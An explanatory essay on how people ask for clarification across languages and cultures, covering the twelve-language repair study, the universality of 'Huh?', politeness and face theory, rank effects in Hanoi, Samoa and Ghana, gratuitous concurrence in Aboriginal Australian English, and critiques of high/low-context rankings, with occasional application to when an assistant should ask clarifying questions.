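Researchers working on English had proposed that hearers choose the most specific format they can. Someone who has heard everything except a name, for example, would ask "Who?" rather than "Huh?" Nobody can directly observe how much a hearer has understood, so Dingemanse and colleagues looked at circumstances that make hearing or following harder. If the proposal is right, open requests should be more common then. They estimated the following probabilities, changing one circumstance at a time.

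| Circumstance | Chance that the signal is an open request |
|---|---|
| No particular difficulty | 39% |
| Noise during the trouble source | 78% |
| Someone else talking at the same time | 76% |
| Hearer busy with something else | 76% |
| Trouble source is an answer, not a question | 9% |
| Other talk came between the trouble source and the signal | 16% |

Answers are easier to follow because the person who asked already knows roughly what to expect. The circumstances affected the choice in the same direction in all 12 languages.

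Hearers also became more specific when a first attempt failed. On a second or later try, the chance of an open request fell to between 17 and 20 per cent. The mother who asked "Who?" at the family meal was told "Phillips", but she didn't know who that was. She then asked, "Who's Phillips?", and learned that he was Pam Bensen's husband.

The evidence fits the proposal, but it does not show that everyone who could have said "Who?" did so. Open requests still made up an estimated 39 per cent of signals when the researchers had noted no particular difficulty. Some of those hearers may have been daydreaming, which is hard to code from a video, and others may have used an open request because it was easier.

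Specific signals also shift work from the speaker to the hearer. Open requests averaged 3.7 written characters, restricted requests 10.4 and restricted offers 13.0. The fix became shorter relative to the trouble source in the same order, since a speaker may have to repeat a whole sentence after "Huh?" but can often answer a guess with "yes". The signal and fix together were about as long as the trouble source, but about 1.7 times as long as randomly chosen turns.

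Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism in this, because a selfish hearer could always say "Huh?" and leave the work to the other person. But a specific question is more likely to get the hearer the missing information quickly, so self-interest could produce much of the same behaviour. Length is only a rough measure of effort, since "Cars?" is almost as short as "Huh?" but the hearer has to think of it first.

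### "Huh?"

Words for the same thing usually sound different in unrelated languages. "What?" is *shto* in Russian, *ke* in Spanish (spelled *qué*) and *ti* in Cha'palaa. "Huh?" is an exception. *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* (Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield, 2013) collected published descriptions of 31 languages and found a similar word in all of them, such as *ha* in Icelandic, *e* in Japanese and *hã* in Chintang, a language of Nepal.

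Published descriptions rarely give the exact pronunciation of such a word, so the researchers also examined 196 recorded examples from 10 of the languages. Every example had one syllable. The vowel always fell in the same small region, roughly between the vowels of "bet" and "father", and people never rounded their lips. Any consonant at the start was an *h* or a catch in the throat.

The researchers regard "Huh?" as a word rather than an instinctive noise like a grunt or a cry, because its details depend on the language and children have to learn the local version. Spanish speakers use a vowel close to the ordinary Spanish *e*, while Cha'palaa speakers use one closer to *a*. The pitch rises in most of the languages, but in Icelandic and Cha'palaa it falls, as it does in those languages' questions with words like "what" and "who".

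They explain the similarity by *convergent evolution*, the process by which unrelated species develop similar features under similar conditions. Hearers in any language sometimes need to signal a problem quickly, and a short, easy syllable that sounds like a question does this well. Different languages could therefore have arrived at almost the same word without inheriting it from a common ancestor. The recordings fit this account, but they show only the word's present forms, not how it changed.

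An earlier comparison of 21 languages, *Huh? What?*, found the interjection in all the spoken ones. In most of them, people could also use a question word such as "what?"

### What differs between languages

People build the three formats from whatever their language provides. Lao has a set of short particles that go at the end of a phrase. One of them, *vaa*, marks a conclusion the speaker has just drawn and wants to check, so adding it to a guess produces a restricted offer. Mandarin speakers can repeat part of a sentence with a questioning intonation to ask for an explanation, or with the particle *a* at the end to ask for confirmation.

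In English, intonation can distinguish two kinds of "Who?" With rising pitch, it usually means the hearer didn't catch or recognise a name. With falling pitch, it means the hearer doesn't know whom a word like "he" refers to. Intonation can also mislead. Italian speakers can repeat part of a sentence with a high rise to invite the other person to complete it, but Dingemanse and Enfield point out that a similar-sounding repeat in English suggests the speaker has made a mistake.

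Languages also differ in how often people use each format. The table gives figures for English and Lao from the twelve-language project, and for Vietnamese from a separate study, *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* (Sidnell and Vũ, 2024). That study used five categories, which the table combines into three.

| Format | English (175 signals) | Lao (207 signals) | Vietnamese (87 signals) |
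|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Restricted request | 34% | 25% | 14% |
| Restricted offer | 42% | 55% | 63% |

Open requests were about equally common in the three languages, but Lao and Vietnamese speakers offered guesses more often than English speakers did. The samples are small, and the difference could partly reflect what people were talking about. The wording of open requests also differed. English speakers said "What?" and "Huh?" 17 times each, while Lao speakers used their equivalent of "Huh?" 40 times and a question word only twice.

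Such differences also exist among speakers of the same language. Alexander Haselow's *Dealing with trouble in conversation in English-speaking cultures* (English World-Wide, 2021) compares repair in several varieties of English. The practices were very similar overall, but speakers of different varieties differed in how often they used each format and how they preferred to restore understanding. Knowing that someone is writing in English is therefore not enough to tell which kind of question they are used to.

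### Signals from people who have understood

People also use these formats when they have no trouble understanding. In one of Kendrick's examples, James says of a housemate who has left the room, "It was much easier with him." Kerry says "What?" James repeats the remark, adding "in here", and Kerry replies that the housemate just breaks out into song. Her "What?" seems to have been the first hint that she disagreed.

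Speakers know that a signal of not understanding can hint that they have said something wrong, and they sometimes respond to that hint. A Lao speaker asks someone, "You're going to Na Phok?" and hears "Huh?" The speaker then asks, "You're *not* going to Na Phok?", and the answer is no. Enfield suggests that the speaker took the "Huh?" as a sign that the expected answer was wrong. Similarly, someone who makes a request may hear a clarifying question as reluctance or criticism.

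#### Seniority in Vietnamese

Vietnamese speakers usually refer to themselves and each other with family terms, even when they are unrelated. A man might call himself *anh*, "elder brother", and the person he is talking to *em*, "younger sibling". Because two speakers can't use the same term for each other, almost every sentence shows who is senior.

Sidnell and Vũ studied 96 cases of repair among 19 people in cafés and restaurants in Hanoi. Everyone in each group belonged to the same generation, but most still treated one another as senior or junior. Of the 18 signals like "Huh?", seniors directed 13 at juniors, juniors directed only 2 at seniors, and people who treated each other as equals exchanged the other 3. In one of the exceptions, a customer asked a waitress whether the wings printed on her T-shirt let her fly. The waitress said *dạ?*, which also expresses respect, instead of the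 usual *ha?*.

Juniors more often repeated what a senior had said and asked for confirmation. They made 21 of the 30 repeats. In one conversation, a younger woman asks some older women where they go swimming. They name a place, Định Công, and she says, "Định Công?" One of them nods and says yes. She had evidently heard the name. Sidnell and Vũ argue that such repeats show a senior that the junior has listened carefully. Seniors sometimes used repeats too, but not always kindly. One used a series of them to press a younger woman on whether she prayed at the full moon.

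Sidnell and Vũ conclude that juniors do more of the work of maintaining mutual understanding, which is similar to what Elinor Ochs found in Samoa. They do not consider this exploitation, because the same person can be junior to one friend and senior to another, and everyone is senior more often as they get older.

The recordings contained only 18 signals like "Huh?", all from three of the five conversations, so a few speakers could have had a large effect. Seniors may also have been busy with something else more often, and being busy made open requests more likely in the twelve-language study. The other formats, such as "What?" about a particular noun or a guess in the hearer's own words, showed no clear difference by seniority. But Sidnell and Vũ also report that Vietnamese speakers consider an open request to a senior rude or abrupt, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the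 difference in open requests.

If the pattern is real, how people ask depends on their rank as well as on how much they have understood. A junior may avoid "Huh?" even after missing an entire sentence, and a senior may use it after missing one word. The analysis of format choice in the twelve-language study covered factors such as noise, attention and eye contact, but apparently not rank.

### How far the universality claim goes

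Dingemanse and colleagues interpret their results as support for the *pragmatic universals hypothesis*, which holds that people everywhere use language in largely similar ways, even though grammars differ widely. For repair, this means that every language has the three formats, that each format divides the work in roughly the same way, and that the same circumstances make people more or less specific. The hypothesis allows differences in how often people ask and which questions they find polite, and Dingemanse and colleagues accept that the balance between formats may vary.

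Twelve languages are a small sample of the world's roughly 7,000, but these 12 are unusually varied. They include a signed language and are used in communities ranging from small villages to large industrial societies, so they are unlikely to share such a detailed system by accident. The evidence that the details are the same everywhere is weaker, because it often consists of finding no significant difference between languages. With fewer than 200 cases for a typical language, moderate differences could go unnoticed.

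A more important limit is that the participants were mostly relatives, friends and neighbours in familiar places. They could see one another, knew a lot about one another and risked little by asking. The study provides little evidence of how a customer questions a shopkeeper or an employee questions a manager.

Samples of informal conversation can miss some of these signals. Enfield describes a Lao signal, *qan-daj* (literally "which one"), that seems more suitable between strangers and never occurs in his 3 hours and 25 minutes of informal conversation. He found an example at a market, where a shopper asked whether a woman who had just given birth could eat a certain cut of meat, and the seller replied *qan-daj*, the equivalent of "What's that again?" A colleague also heard it during a nearly violent argument on a pétanque court, so it may mark distance more than politeness.

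### Repair in writing

The twelve-language study also covers only face-to-face conversation. In writing, a reader can reread a sentence, but the writer may have left by the time the reader asks about it. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, studied 25 English-language communities on the discussion site. They sampled 150 posts from each, with all their comments, and coded some of the discussions by hand. They then trained a language model on these examples to find signals in all of the roughly 158,000 posts and comments.

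In one hand-coded example, someone asks for a simple explanation of potential difference. A reader replies, "Gravitational? Electrical?", and the first person answers, "Electrical please". The reader noticed two possible meanings and offered both, which made the clarifying question easy to answer.

People signalled that they had not understood in 58 per cent of the written discussions. Of the 355 signals that Goddard and Gillespie classified by hand, 189 were restricted offers and 158 were restricted requests. Only 8, about 2 per cent, were open requests such as "Huh?", compared with 23 per cent in Kendrick's spoken English data. This difference makes sense if people say "Huh?" mainly when they have missed something, because background noise and overlapping speech cannot obscure written words.

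The more striking difference is that 45 per cent of signals in the full set received no reply. A typical chain of comments was only three turns long, and a question in the last comment goes unanswered by definition. In the hand-coded cases, the original writer supplied the fix in 187 and another reader answered instead in 102. Another reader can help with a question about a fact, but can only guess what the writer meant.

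The figure of 45 per cent may be too high for repair in the strict sense. Only 66 of the 355 hand-coded signals, or 19 per cent, went without a fix. Goddard and Gillespie also define repair more broadly than Kendrick does. They include questions such as "But why can't you?", whereas Kendrick treats "why" as a request for a reason, not as a sign of trouble. The highest rate of signals, 34 per cent of posts and comments, was in a community where users interview celebrities and other notable people, and many of these signals may have been ordinary interview questions.

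Even at the lower figure, a written question can easily go unanswered. In the ask-or-guess rule, this lowers *a*, the chance of a usable reply, and makes guessing more attractive. Reddit is probably an extreme case, because its users are mostly strangers and can ignore a question without consequences. Someone who has asked an assistant to book a table has more reason to reply, because they still want the table. But if they have put their phone away, they won't answer even a perfectly specific question, and the table won't be booked.

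## When a question offends: politeness, rank and responsibility for being understood

In Hanoi, juniors rarely say "Huh?" to seniors, although it is the quickest way to ask for a repetition. Linguists usually explain such restraint with the concept of *face*, the public standing that people claim for themselves and protect in one another. People can lose face by making a mistake in public, and can damage someone else's face by drawing attention to that person's mistake.

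The sociologist Erving Goffman made face central to the study of everyday encounters in a 1955 essay that drew partly on Chinese ideas. In 1944 the anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin had distinguished two Chinese words for face. *Liǎn* is other people's confidence in someone's moral character, and *miànzi* is the prestige that comes from success.

### How a clarifying question threatens face

The most influential theory of politeness comes from Brown and Levinson's *Universals in language usage* (1978). They compared polite speech in English, Tamil (southern India and Sri Lanka) and Tzeltal (Mexico), three unrelated languages, and found very similar constructions in all of them. They explained the similarity by two wants that they believed adults everywhere share. *Negative face* is the want to act without interference from others, and *positive face* is the want for others to approve of one's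 wants. Anything a person says that goes against either want is a *face-threatening act*.

A clarifying question can threaten the negative face of the person who made the request, because it takes their time and presses them to reply. It can threaten their positive face by implying that they expressed themselves badly. It may also threaten the asker's own positive face by making the asker look ignorant or inattentive.

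A question can also protect face. *Chinese Politeness* discusses a conversation in which someone complains that "they stopped me from selling cigarettes" that morning. After a second's silence, the listener asks, "From selling cigarettes?", and the speaker changes it to "buying". The listener seems to have noticed the slip but let the speaker correct it. Chen suggests that people do this because correcting someone would threaten their face more than asking would. Asking is also practical, because the speaker knows best what they meant.

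Brown and Levinson describe several ways to deal with a threat to face. Someone who needs to know the size of a party before booking a restaurant could use any of these.

| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask directly | "How many people?" |
| Be friendly | "Great choice! How many of you are going?" |
| Be deferential | "Sorry to trouble you, but could I check how many people are coming?" |
| Hint | "They have tables for two, four and eight." |
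| Avoid the question | Guess the number |

According to the theory, people move down this list as the threat becomes more serious. Brown and Levinson propose that a speaker estimates its weight, *W*, by adding three amounts:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*.

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. When someone asks a clarifying question, the speaker is the person asking it and the hearer is the person who made the original request.

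Invented scores from 0 to 5 show how the sum works. A new employee who asks a director "How many people?" might face a distance of 4, a power difference of 5 and an imposition of 1, for a total of 10. The same question to a colleague at the next desk might score 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If that colleague wants a restaurant recommendation, "How much can you afford?" would be a useful question, but it could raise the imposition to 5 and the total to 6.

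The total corresponds roughly to the social part of *c*, the cost of asking in the ask-or-guess rule. In the example, the employee could also ask the colleague what the director probably wants, an option the rule leaves out.

Simply adding up factors such as power and familiarity is unlikely to be accurate, because old friends may care very little about a difference in power that would matter a great deal between strangers. More deferential wording can also make things worse. Leech and Larina, in *Politeness*, give the example of "Could I possibly interrupt?", which can sound coldly sarcastic to relatives who are monopolising a conversation. A hint may also be so polite that the other person misses it. Chen cites a 1988 study by Charlotte Linde in which this kind of softening contributed to communication failures in aviation.

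### Objections from Japan and China

Lim reports in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that the largest body of disagreement with the theory concerns its claim to apply in every culture. The Japanese linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, two of the best-known critics, objected to the theory's picture of an individual who assesses a threat and picks a strategy. They argued that politeness in Japanese depends more on recognising one's place in relation to others.

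One of Matsumoto's examples is the sentence "Today is Saturday." Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* explains that a Japanese speaker can end it with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on the relationship with the hearer. The sentence hardly threatens anyone's face, but the speaker still has to choose an ending, so the polite endings cannot exist only to soften threats.

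The same applies to clarifying questions. To ask how many people are coming, a friend can say *Nan-nin?*, while a restaurant host asks a customer *Nan-mei-sama desu ka?* The host's wording suits the role, and even a customer who was delighted to be asked would expect it.

Matsumoto also discusses *dōzo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a phrase used much like "Nice to meet you" that literally means "Please treat me favourably." In Brown and Levinson's terms this is an imposition, yet the phrase is polite. Matsumoto explains that it acknowledges the speaker's position relative to the other person. A junior's question might sometimes work in the same way, by acknowledging that the senior knows better. Brown and Levinson's formula does not allow for this, because in it the senior's power can only add to the threat.

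Ide calls politeness of this kind *wakimae*, or "discernment", and contrasts it with *volition*, the deliberate use of a strategy. *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness* traces *wakimae* to the many Japanese expressions that show a speaker's attitude to the situation, and to the Japanese sense of self, which distinguishes between *uchi*, one's own group, and *soto*, the people outside it.

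The linguist Yueguo Gu made a related objection in a 1990 article on modern Chinese. Gu argued that a host who keeps pressing a guest to stay for dinner is showing the warmth that politeness requires, and that Chinese speakers would not normally see this as a threat to the guest's freedom. Gu also emphasised that politeness is a set of norms that society enforces, as well as a means to an individual's ends.

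Pizziconi agrees that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms, but rejects Matsumoto's claim that a wish to preserve personal territory is alien to Japanese speakers. One counterexample comes from the linguist Akio Kamio. A Japanese speaker can tell someone flatly *Kimi wa hashagi-sugi da*, "You're overexcited", or soften it to *Kimi, hashagi-sugi ja nai no*, roughly "Aren't you a bit overexcited?" The softer version treats the other person as the authority on their own feelings. Pizziconi concludes that speakers of different languages protect face by similar means, but that cultures differ in what counts as losing face and in how much open attention face needs.

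Leech and Larina also reject an absolute divide between East and West. They treat group and individual values as matters of degree, and argue that polite people everywhere place a high value on others' wants and a low value on their own. This could explain both the insistent Chinese host and their example of an English speaker who says that a friend must come to stay and won't take no for an answer. They add that Brown and Levinson themselves expected the principles to be applied differently across cultures and groups.

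Some of the disagreement may be about what the word "politeness" means. Dimitrova-Galaczi argues in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that distinguishing the everyday idea more clearly from the technical one would settle part of it. For example, a Chinese host may never think of insisting as a strategy, but a theorist could still describe it as one.

Chinese speakers don't all follow the same norms either. Chen found that Brown and Levinson's theory explained how American English speakers responded to compliments, while a principle of modesty explained how Chinese speakers did. But *Politeness in contemporary Chinese* (He, 2011) argues that norms vary within China, and examines how generations differ in giving and answering compliments. A general rule about Chinese politeness might therefore fit a user's grandparents better than the user.

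If Brown and Levinson are right, people can make most clarifying questions acceptable by softening them enough. But if politeness depends mainly on place, better wording may not help a junior whose role does not include questioning the boss. The evidence from Hanoi suggests a mixture, since juniors there do ask seniors for clarification but tend to use a format that suits their rank.

### Guessing aloud in Samoa

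People who say that asking is rude in a certain culture may mean different things. Some may dislike direct questions and prefer the other person to guess silently. Others may object to a question from a subordinate but happily answer it from an equal. Still others may dislike hearing guesses about their thoughts but not mind being asked "What?"

When an American toddler says something unclear, a parent will often guess what the child means and ask, "You want the ball?" In *Talking to children in Western Samoa*, Elinor Ochs (1982) compared such conversations in Anglo middle-class families with those in rural Western Samoa, now called Samoa. The Samoan caregivers were more likely to ignore the unclear remark or ask the child to repeat it. In Ochs's terms, they preferred a *minimal grasp* (roughly an open request) to an *expressed guess* (roughly a restricted offer).

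Ochs, Alessandro Duranti and Martha Platt recorded six young children and their families in one village in the late 1970s. The researchers' presence could affect how people spoke. Mageo (1992), an anthropologist who reviewed Ochs's later book on the research, says people spoke formally when Ochs sat at the front of the house, where Samoans feel obliged to be especially polite. Ochs moved to other parts of the house to hear more ordinary conversation.

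Ochs links the preference for "What?" partly to rank. To guess what a toddler means, an adult has to take the child's point of view and do some of the child's work of making the meaning clear. In the Samoan families, people of lower rank were supposed to adapt to those above them. They clarified their own remarks for superiors, who did not do the same for them. Someone who needed to know more about an elder's instructions would find out from people of their own rank.

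Close attention could make some questions unnecessary. The Samoan value of *fa'aaloalo*, or respect, includes attending to other people. Ochs was amazed by how well villagers could follow distant conversations and keep track of several at once. Mageo adds that the verb *fa'alogo* means both "listen" and "obey".

The other link is that Ochs found Samoans reluctant to speculate aloud about what someone else was thinking. A caregiver who asks "What?" instead of guessing "You want the ball?" leaves the child to put the thought into words. Caregivers also treated a small child's early speech as nonsense and encouraged the child to imitate older people, so they had less reason than American parents to look for meaning in what the child said.

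Mageo proposes a deeper explanation, that Samoans tend to keep private experience apart from social life, which leaves them few ways to learn what others are thinking. Recordings of clarification cannot support a claim this large. Someone who declines to say what another person means may still have a good idea of it, and would need one to carry out a vague instruction.

The findings come from one village nearly fifty years ago, and mainly from talk with small children. They do not show that Samoan adults avoid guessing when they talk to one another. Mageo also criticises Ochs for paying little attention to conflict. Parents complained that their children were "hard to make listen", so people did not always follow the rules of respect.

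#### Samoan families in Los Angeles

In *Syncretic Practice*, Reynolds (1996) compared the recordings from Western Samoa with newer ones of three children in large Samoan families in Los Angeles. These families still used open requests, although the Samoan *'ea* or *a* had begun to sound like the English "huh". In one recording, a girl holds up a piece of bread and asks her father if she can eat it. He says the equivalent of "What?", and she asks again. He then remarks that she eats first and asks afterwards.

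Reynolds found that children could make open requests to adults too. A mother tells her daughter Luina to look at "that right there" on a page. Luina says "Huh?", her mother repeats the words, and Luina says "What?" Her mother then points and says, "These." In Reynolds's account, a child could appropriately question an adult this way but not in other formats, such as a guess.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern in Hanoi, where repeating a senior's words is more polite than "Huh?" An instruction to defer to seniors would therefore not be enough for an assistant to choose the right question.

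Luina's mother also clarified her words for someone of lower rank, which we would not expect from Ochs's description. But this is the only example Reynolds gives of a child asking an adult for clarification. The exchange could reflect a change in Los Angeles, an exception that also existed in Samoa, or one mother's patience.

The use of "huh" to invite agreement was also changing. Samoan adults can add it to a statement, as when one grandfather says that corned beef is "too fat, huh". Some children in Los Angeles used it this way with adults, though not always successfully. A boy called Seuseu asked to go to the park and kept adding "huh?" while his mother was helping his sister with homework, but she ignored him. Luina told her mother, "You thought I took the tape from school, huh?", and kept trying until she got an answer.

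Reynolds studied only three households, which made it hard to separate a change in culture from differences between families. Seuseu had ten siblings, for example, so his mother had practical reasons to ignore interruptions. Still, the recordings show that people can keep one custom after moving to another country while changing a closely related one.

### Questioning a superior among the Gonja

Brown and Levinson's theory first appeared in *Questions and Politeness* (1978), edited by the anthropologist Esther Goody. Her own chapter is about questions among the Gonja of northern Ghana, whom she had studied since the 1950s.

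Goody points out that a question requires a response, so asking one can imply a right to make demands. Gonja seniors often used questions to control juniors or make them account for themselves. "Where have you been?" can be an accusation as well as a request for information. Because people were used to hearing questions as an exercise of authority, a junior who only wanted information could seem to be challenging a senior. Goody found that juniors seldom asked seniors questions to get information, and that young people learned skills largely by watching.

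Goody relied on long observation and did not count how often juniors asked questions, so the size of the effect is unclear. The research is several decades old, and customs elsewhere in Ghana may differ. In the Siwu recording, for example, Sesi simply asked his mother "What?"

The purpose of a question may matter as well as the asker's rank. Sesi asked so that he could do what his mother wanted. Clarifying an elder's request helps the elder get what they want, whereas a question about some other matter may benefit only the junior who asks it. Clarifying questions may therefore be less risky than Goody's findings suggest.

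### Indirect questions and incomplete answers

In a 1982 article, the linguist Diana Eades described how Aboriginal people in south-east Queensland sought information from one another. They mainly spoke English but did not follow the same rules as most white Australians. To find out an everyday fact, such as where someone was going, they often made a statement with rising intonation and let the other person confirm or correct it. For more important or personal matters, they mentioned something they already knew, hinted at what they wanted to find out, and waited.

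The other person might reply after a long silence or on another occasion. Eades explains that this left people free to decide whether to share what they knew. In a courtroom or an interview, a listener used to quick replies may mistake such a silence for ignorance or evasion. A chat assistant similarly cannot tell whether someone who has not replied is thinking, would rather not say or has left.

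Eades's fieldwork was in one region more than forty years ago, so it is not a guide to Aboriginal Australians in general.

Even an acceptable question achieves little if the answer is vague. Before going to Samoa, Ochs did fieldwork in a village in the highlands of Madagascar. *The Universality of Conversational Postulates* (1976), which she published under the name Elinor Keenan, uses that fieldwork to test the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that hearers normally expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation requires.

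Suppose someone asks, "Where is your mother?" and is told, "She's either in the house or at the market." An English speaker would usually conclude that the person answering does not know which, because anyone who knew would have said so. Keenan found that people in the Malagasy village often gave answers like this when they knew more, and that their neighbours did not assume they were ignorant.

Keenan gave two reasons why people withheld information. In a small village where everyone knew one another's business, news was scarce and having some brought prestige. People also feared blame if they committed themselves to something that proved false or caused trouble. For example, they were wary of saying exactly when an event would happen, in case it did not. They were more forthcoming with close relatives and about unimportant things, and women were more forthcoming than men. Keenan kept Grice's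 idea and proposed using it to compare when people in different communities give the information that others need.

These findings, from a single community around 1970, apply only partly to clarifying questions. A villager might gain nothing by saying where their mother was, but someone who wants a restaurant table has a good reason to say how many people are coming. Fear of blame could still matter, since a requester who replies "whatever you think best" is less responsible for a bad choice.

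### Saying yes without agreeing

An answer can also be clear but misleading. The sociologist Kenneth Liberman studied communication between Aboriginal people and white Australians in Central Australia. Around 1980 he began writing about what he called *gratuitous concurrence*, which means saying yes to a question without necessarily agreeing with it or even understanding it. If the question is negative, such as "You didn't see him?", the answer may be no.

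People may do this to be courteous, to show that they are willing to cooperate, or to end an uncomfortable conversation. Eades, who studied gratuitous concurrence in the legal system, found it especially likely when the questioner has more power and asks a series of yes-or-no questions.

In *R v Anunga* (1976), Justice William Forster of the Northern Territory's Supreme Court set out guidelines for police who question Aboriginal suspects. Forster observed that many would give whatever answer they thought the questioner wanted. Asking "Do you understand?" is therefore not enough, because a suspect can say yes without understanding. Under the guidelines, an officer who has explained the right to remain silent should ask the suspect to explain it back, phrase by phrase.

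Restricted offers have the same weakness. Suppose the asker's guess is right with probability *p*, and the requester always says yes to a correct guess. Let *g* be the probability that the requester also says yes to a wrong one. After a yes, the probability that the guess is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

If an asker's guess about what the requester meant has a probability of *p* = 0.8 of being right, and the requester never accepts a wrong guess, a yes makes it certain that the guess is right. If the requester accepts wrong guesses half the time (*g* = 0.5), a yes raises the probability only to about 0.89. If the requester always accepts them (*g* = 1), the probability stays at 0.8, because the requester would have said yes whatever the asker suggested.

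In the ask-or-guess rule, *a* is the chance of a usable answer. For a restricted offer, 1 − *g* replaces *a*, as long as a requester who rejects a guess then supplies the right answer. Asking becomes less worthwhile as *g* rises. A false yes may also discourage the asker from checking again before acting.

In a community like the one Eades described, a statement for the other person to confirm is less intrusive than a direct question, but it is also easy to agree to without meaning it. The direct question "How many people?" avoids this problem because "yes" would not answer it. The asker could also invite the requester to describe the evening they have in mind, though that takes more effort and some people may find it more intrusive.

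Not every yes from an Aboriginal speaker is gratuitous, and other people also say yes this way. Survey researchers have long known that some respondents agree with almost any statement. A polite no can be equally unreliable, as in the Persian custom of *taarof*, where people may refuse an offer they would like to accept.

### Who has to make the meaning clear

People may disagree about whether a misunderstanding is the speaker's fault or the listener's. The linguist John Hinds argued in 1987 that in English the speaker or writer is mainly responsible for successful communication, while in Japanese the listener or reader is. He tells of an American woman in Tokyo whose taxi driver took her to the wrong hotel. She apologised for not speaking more clearly, and the driver replied that he should have listened more carefully.

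The story fits Hinds's argument, but both people in it may simply have been polite. Leech and Larina propose that polite people everywhere place a low value on themselves. If so, the two would have taken the blame in any language.

In Ochs's account of Samoa, responsibility for clearing up an unclear remark depended more on rank than on who had made it. People of lower rank had to repeat their own unclear remarks and work out what their superiors meant.

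Duranti studied council meetings in the same Samoan village where Ochs did research. He found that people often held speakers responsible for the consequences of their words, whatever the speakers had intended.

An insincere yes can shift the blame onto someone who never agreed. In a Brisbane case that Eades analysed, six police officers picked up three Aboriginal boys, aged 12 to 14, one night in 1994, drove them to an industrial area several miles away and left them there. Prosecutors charged the officers with unlawfully depriving the boys of their liberty, so it mattered whether the boys had gone willingly. At a hearing in 1995, a defence lawyer put it to one of the boys that he had known he did not have to go. The boy said no. The lawyer told him not to lie and repeated the question until he said yes.

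The magistrate dismissed the charges. Eades argues that the lawyers exploited gratuitous concurrence to make it look as if the boys had consented. Much less is at stake when an assistant asks, "You mean this Friday?", but a user who says yes out of politeness may still get a booking for the wrong day and a written record that they approved it.

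## Sorting cultures into direct and indirect

People in Hanoi and Samoan families in Los Angeles have almost opposite customs about saying "Huh?" to a senior, though outsiders might call both groups equally indirect. Guides for travellers and managers tend to skip such details and place whole countries on a single scale from direct to indirect. The scale is tempting for designers of AI assistants, who may know little about a user beyond their country.

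### High and low context

The best-known way of sorting cultures into direct and indirect comes from *Beyond Culture* (1976), by the American anthropologist Edward Hall. In a *high-context* message, the people communicating already have most of the information, and the words supply very little. In a *low-context* message, the words supply nearly all of it. Hall's example of the first is twins who grew up together, and his example of the second is two lawyers in a courtroom.

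Hall and Hall's *Understanding Cultural Differences* describes Japanese, Arab and Mediterranean peoples as high-context, and Americans, Germans, Swiss and Scandinavians as low-context. In their account, people in high-context cultures constantly keep up with their relatives, friends, colleagues and clients, so they need little background for an ordinary transaction. People in low-context cultures keep the parts of their lives more separate and need the background each time.

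If this is right, requesters in high-context cultures should leave more out and be more irritated by questions about it, because they think an attentive person would already know. Recipients in low-context cultures should ask more. Hall and Hall tell a story that fits. Japanese colleagues asked them at short notice to suggest participants for a small conference. The Halls first wanted to know what the conference was about and what the participants would have to do, and their colleagues took this as obstruction.

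But the prediction depends on people having the shared background. Hall and Hall place the French well above Germans and Americans on the scale, yet they report that French people evaluating an unfamiliar business want to see everything and keep asking until they do. A high-context person who lacks the background may ask more questions than a low-context one.

An assistant often lacks the context too. In the restaurant example, where a guess had an 80 per cent chance of being right, a question was worth asking if it was less trouble than losing 1.8 minutes. If a high-context requester leaves out so much that the best guess is right only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 minutes. The question could then bother this requester more than twice as much and still be worth asking. So even if Hall was right about a country, it would not follow that an assistant should ask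 less there.

### Ask culture and guess culture

A more recent contrast, between "ask cultures" and "guess cultures", began as a comment on the website Ask MetaFilter. In January 2007, a user wanted advice on turning away an unwelcome house guest, and Andrea Donderi replied that the two people had probably grown up with different rules. In an ask culture, people can ask for anything as long as they accept that the answer may be no. In a guess culture, they avoid asking unless fairly sure of a yes, and drop hints in the hope of an offer.

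Donderi was writing about families. The journalist Oliver Burkeman made the idea famous in a 2010 column in *The Guardian* and extended it to countries, describing Japan as a guess culture and Russians as askers. Neither offered measurements.

The contrast is about whether to make a request at all, whereas a clarifying question comes after a request. A person who would never ask a friend for a bed may have no trouble asking "Which Friday?" once the friend has offered a bed. The guessing also differs, because in Donderi's guess culture the requester guesses whether the answer will be yes, while in the ask-or-guess rule the recipient guesses what the requester meant.

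When someone hints, what they leave unsaid affects what it is proper to ask. If an acquaintance mentions that hotels in your city are expensive, asking "Are you asking to stay with us?" forces them to make the request they were trying to avoid, while "When are you coming?" does not. People have less reason to hint to software, since asking it to book a restaurant is hardly asking a favour, so the contrast may matter less for an assistant than for a host.

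### Rankings without measurements

The claim that some messages rely on context more than others is easy to accept, but the evidence for ranking countries this way is much weaker. The University of Sydney's *Why context counts*, a review of *Beyond Culture*, calls the ten or so pages on high and low context the most valuable part of the book, but criticizes Hall for filling much of the rest with personal experiences and even hearsay.

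Later research did little to fix this. In *Beyond culture or beyond control?*, Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011) systematically reviewed studies that used the scale. They found that most of the studies classified countries on inadequate evidence, and that the findings were mixed and often contradictory. They judged the usual rankings to be flawed or, at best, very limited. If a researcher takes two countries' labels from an earlier paper and then finds a difference between the countries, that does not show that context caused it.

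Hall and Hall accept that individuals differ within a culture, but argue that the label is still helpful because the culture influences everyone in it. How helpful it is depends on how much people in the same country differ from one another. Researchers have measured this for values, which are related to directness but distinct from it. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of research on national culture, reports that nationality explains only about 2 to 4 per cent of the differences between individuals in surveys by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose own figure was 4.2 per cent.

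Suppose a study compares equal numbers of people from two countries, and the scores in each country follow bell curves of the same width. If country explains 4 per cent of the variation, the two averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. A random person from the higher-scoring country would then score above a random person from the other about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the countries did not differ. Two countries at opposite ends of a ranking would differ more than this, and directness may vary more between countries than values do.

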